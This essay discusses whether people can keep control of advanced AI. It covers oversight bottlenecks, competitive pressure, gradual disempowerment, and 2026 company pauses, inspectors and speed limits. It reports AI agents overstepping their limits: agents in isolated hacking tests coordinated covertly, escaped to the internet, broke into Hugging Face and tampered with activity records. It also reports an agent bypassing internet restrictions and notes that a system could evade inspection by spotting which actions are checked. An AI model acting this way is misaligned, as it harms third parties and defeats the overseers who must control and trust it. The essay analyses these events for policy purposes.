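Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people might react too slowly to control machines, just as a slow driver may hit a wall before she brakes. He was responding to the assumption that people would always control machines because they could criticise and correct them. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had "better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want.

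Suppose a manager spends eight hours a day approving an AI system's decisions. At 200 decisions a day, she has nearly two and a half minutes for each. At 10,000, she has less than three seconds, and her approval is worthless even though nobody has taken away her right to refuse.

One solution is to decide in advance when a machine must stop. Trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone can follow, so American stock exchanges normally halt all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. The automatic halt gives people time to think. It works because a fall in prices is easy to measure and regulators could agree beforehand on how large a fall was dangerous, but it offers no protection against a danger that nobody thought to measure.

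### Checking what nobody could have produced

People can often check an answer that they couldn't have found. Nobody has a practical way to recover two 300-digit prime numbers from their product on an ordinary computer, but anyone can multiply two proposed factors and see whether they are right. People can also use Lean to check a proof they couldn't have found, provided that someone has read the definitions.

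Checking that an AI system will never act against its instructions is much harder, because that claim covers situations that haven't come up yet. Past behaviour is also a poor guide to rare faults. Suppose a system takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and an inspector examines one per cent at random. On average her sample contains one harmful action, but it has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. She also has to recognise the harm, and she may find none if the system can tell which actions she will examine.

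Owners, patients and voters direct more capable people without checking most of their work. They judge results, ask for second opinions and replace those who do badly. A voter who can't follow the government's budget can listen to the opposition, which has good reason to look for mistakes because it wants to take power.

These methods would work less well with machines. A company can replace a model or have another model review its work. But a second opinion is valuable mainly because the two experts have different interests, and two copies of one model may not. Chan and colleagues describe the reliable use of AI to oversee AI as an unsolved problem, and say that recent systems have become harder to oversee. People would therefore need either machines that accept direction, which is Good's condition of docility, or machines whose aims differ enough for them to expose each other. Wiener doubted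 that complete docility was possible, because he thought a slave could not be both completely intelligent and completely obedient.

OpenAI's leaders go further in an essay of 30 November 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one with exactly the aims its designers intended, if it were far beyond human understanding. This makes sense, because a patient can choose between two operations only if the surgeon can explain what each would mean for her life. If nobody could explain the machines' options this way, people could not give meaningful instructions, even to machines that would obey them.

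### Losing to those who don't wait

Suppose two companies have equally good AI systems, but only one requires a person to approve each important step. If that company's systems spend most of their time waiting for people, as Claude's sessions do at Anthropic, the other company can do the same work several times as fast. Unless the approvals prevent expensive mistakes, customers will prefer the faster company, and the slower one will have to drop the approvals or shrink. This could happen even if both companies would rather keep people in charge.

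Rules that bind every competitor can remove this pressure. A haulage firm that let its drivers go without sleep could undercut firms that didn't, so the European Union normally limits driving to nine hours a day and requires a device in the lorry to record driving time. A careful firm then loses nothing by letting its drivers rest, because its competitors' drivers have to rest too.

However, the rule works only because inspectors can read the device and foreign lorries have to use European roads. AI research has no such device yet, and a foreign company can train a model without entering the country that made the rule. If that country controls the supply of advanced chips, it might still have some power over the company.

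Without a common rule, a company's promise to slow down is likely to have exceptions. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each company promise not to advance faster than it safely can, unless keeping the promise would put it behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception is reasonable for a company acting alone, but if two companies each consider the other less cautious, neither has to slow down. Outsiders would need good evidence about both companies to settle who is right.

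Rivals can't simply agree to slow down, either. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors, though agreement could be difficult. Competition law may also forbid companies to agree to hold back their products. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

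### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the competition argument to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even selfish leaders have a reason to keep the population healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines took over the work and wages dwindled, the government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies, and that reason would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this could happen without hostile machines or any single dramatic advance in AI.

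Soldiers who refuse orders can help defeat a coup. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Machines would refuse such an order only if somebody had built them to. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important state functions could allow someone to seize power with the cooperation of fewer people.

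People can now use their influence in one area to correct problems in another. Voters can tax companies that become too powerful, and journalists can expose a corrupt government. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this protection would weaken if people lost influence everywhere at once. Companies run mostly by machines might have the money to shape laws, and other machines might write much of what voters read.

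Institutions sometimes keep supporting people they no longer need. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners who do no paid work, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. Norway has had large oil revenues since the 1970s and is still a democracy, whereas many other governments that depend on oil revenue answer to hardly anyone. Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests that people are more likely to keep their rights if they secure them before being replaced by machines. But Norway still needs its citizens to work and to defend the country. These examples are only partial guides, because no government has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people.

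*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs support, because people who noticed the loss might interrupt the progress. But if the changes were gradual, people might not notice until they had too little influence left to interrupt it.

### Control as ordinary work

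In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to remain in control for decades. They compare AI to electricity, which took a long time to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They also argue that a very capable system has no power over a hospital or an army until people give it some, and that people can do this gradually.

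Narayanan and Kapoor predict that as machines do more, controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to minding machines. This control includes specifying tasks and monitoring the results. The two don't expect a person to approve every action. Engineers can also limit what a system has access to, shut it down automatically when something goes wrong and audit it afterwards.

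They also reject the competition premise, because they think badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. For example, California suspended Cruise's permits for self-driving cars after an accident in 2023. Cruise's owner later gave up on robotaxis, while its rival Waymo expanded.

The evidence from 2026 supports their description of human work better than their expectation that this work will keep AI under control. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people do spend much of their time directing and correcting agents. But Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. A company can use a new model in its own laboratories almost immediately, so the slow spread of technology through hospitals and factories gives people in those laboratories little extra time. Businesses also have less incentive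 to keep AI under control when a mistake hurts outsiders more than it hurts the company.

### An attack that nobody ordered

One such mistake happened in July 2026. OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 of its agents a set of hacking tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. METR and Redwood Research investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the tests were scored.

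The timing supports Wiener. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

The investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. Reading one every ten seconds, for eight hours a day, would have taken a person 24 days. But nobody would have had to read them all, because the agents weren't supposed to communicate. A program that stopped the test at the first message might have prevented the attack. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but the incident doesn't show that control was impossible.

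Narayanan and Kapoor rely on isolation, restricted access and monitoring, among other methods, and the agents got past these or nearly did. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this a failure of engineering that better engineering can correct. The incident also weakens the hope that agents will act as checks on each other, since many that were supposed to work separately cooperated. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the whole internet using a network of hijacked computers. This is only a forecast, but it is why he thinks other companies should react as if the incident had been their own.

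### Companies that stopped

People also halted work on AI several times in 2026:

| When | What the company stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some of its training of frontier models | The July attack and concern about its next model |
| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Further security breaches by its agents |
| September | OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do |
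| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | Time to improve security and alignment |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety in August. Axios reports that the August pause lasted two weeks. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that the September pause followed an incident in which an agent used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot. At the end of November it was still unclear whether the September pause was over.

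These decisions are evidence against the strongest form of the competition premise, that no company could stop alone. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively. Anthropic's delay is in one way more impressive, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his proposals, he considers six weeks very substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

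But the pauses were short or limited. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, says both companies kept releasing frontier models while calling for a slower pace. Anthropic released two in November, then announced its delay on the 30th and paused further general releases. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A company will also lose more by stopping if a few weeks' delay comes to mean falling much further behind.

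The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported citing the *Wall Street Journal*, shows that a company can refuse to sell a model it has already paid to develop. That protects customers, but it wouldn't slow an intelligence explosion if the company kept using the model in its own research. Elon Musk similarly said in response to Amodei that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

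In each case, executives could stop the work because the machines still ran on computers their companies controlled. This was real human authority, but only a few people had it. Hugging Face had no say in whether the July tests went ahead, and neither did the public.

### Inspectors inside the companies

People outside AI companies can't make good decisions about AI research if they don't know what the companies are doing. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving, whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions and what incidents occur. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies. As a precedent, they cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants. In 1987 the commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant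 in Pennsylvania to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

In September 2026, Amodei made a similar proposal as the first step in a plan that would move on to coordination among democratic countries and then worldwide. Evaluators would have the same kind of access to a company as its employees and would check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI promised to do the same. By mid-October, six METR researchers had such access at Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*.

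Giving evaluators access to information doesn't guarantee that everyone else will see it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, which is why the published version leaves out so much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports an argument by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that publishing what drives the acceleration could help other developers go faster. He may be right, but confidential reports to a regulator would let someone outside the company check the evidence without helping competitors, if the regulator had enough expertise to use them.

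The blogger thezvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies, wanting to protect their intellectual property, haven't given evaluators the full access they promised. He also doubts that risk reports and outside tests will achieve much unless somebody can act on a bad result. Evaluators who work at a company's invitation can only warn people, whereas nuclear inspectors are backed by a regulator that can close the plant.

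### A speed limit on self-improvement

Chan and colleagues also suggest a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a law that includes one. Anthropic has already adopted a voluntary version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones, though it may use it for safety research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could become longer. The law Amodei proposes would require a delay of 60 to 90 days.

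A waiting period sets a minimum generation time, so by Ord's theorem it would rule out singular growth if every pass through the loop required a new model. But a 14-day wait is a weak limit, because up to 26 generations could fit into a year. If each one doubled the efficiency of AI, the total gain would be 67-million-fold. A 90-day wait would allow only four generations, for a sixteenfold gain. The real limit would be looser in both cases, because developers could keep improving older models and the software around them during the wait.

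The voluntary wait makes little difference at today's pace either. If one generation takes three months, 14 days lengthens it by about 16 per cent. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that the most dangerous stage of self-improvement takes six generations of Claude, so six waits of 14 days would delay it by only 12 weeks. That is far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped in September to gain by slowing down. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, under his proposed law, would gain about 12 to 18 months and so could meet that hope.

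OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent machines may become relative to people. It would require proof of adequate safeguards before a model passes each threshold. The first threshold would depend largely on whether people could still monitor the model. OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to Webtekno, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some gains from having models reason step by step. A model might therefore become much more capable without reaching the next threshold. OpenAI also does not name a body to enforce the limits.

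### Who would set the pace

Many of Amodei's critics accept that AI should slow down but don't want AI companies to decide how. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leading company has a financial interest in rules that keep every competitor in its current position. Amodei's argument could still be sound, and he agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

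Others distrust the government more. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan would fail if the regulator did, and that nothing ensures the officials who could stop a model would act well. He also expects large companies to write rules that keep out smaller ones, according to Freedom Bunker. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed powers to slow every company except one it favours. A law could reduce the risk by giving courts and several independent bodies a role, though each extra step would delay an emergency decision.

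Some people think slowing down is not enough. Häggström compares it to driving more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Amodei rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits. If every country stopped together, only the first objection would disappear, and he doesn't say whether he would then support a pause.

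The governments that could bring about such an agreement have been unenthusiastic. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to preserve American dominance. That suspicion is understandable, since Amodei supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. The two countries have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help them in an emergency but does not commit either of them to slowing down.

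Legislation is also slow. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Punto Informatico thinks a law is more likely under the Democratic Congress that takes office in January 2027, but Trump could veto it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with very little preparation.
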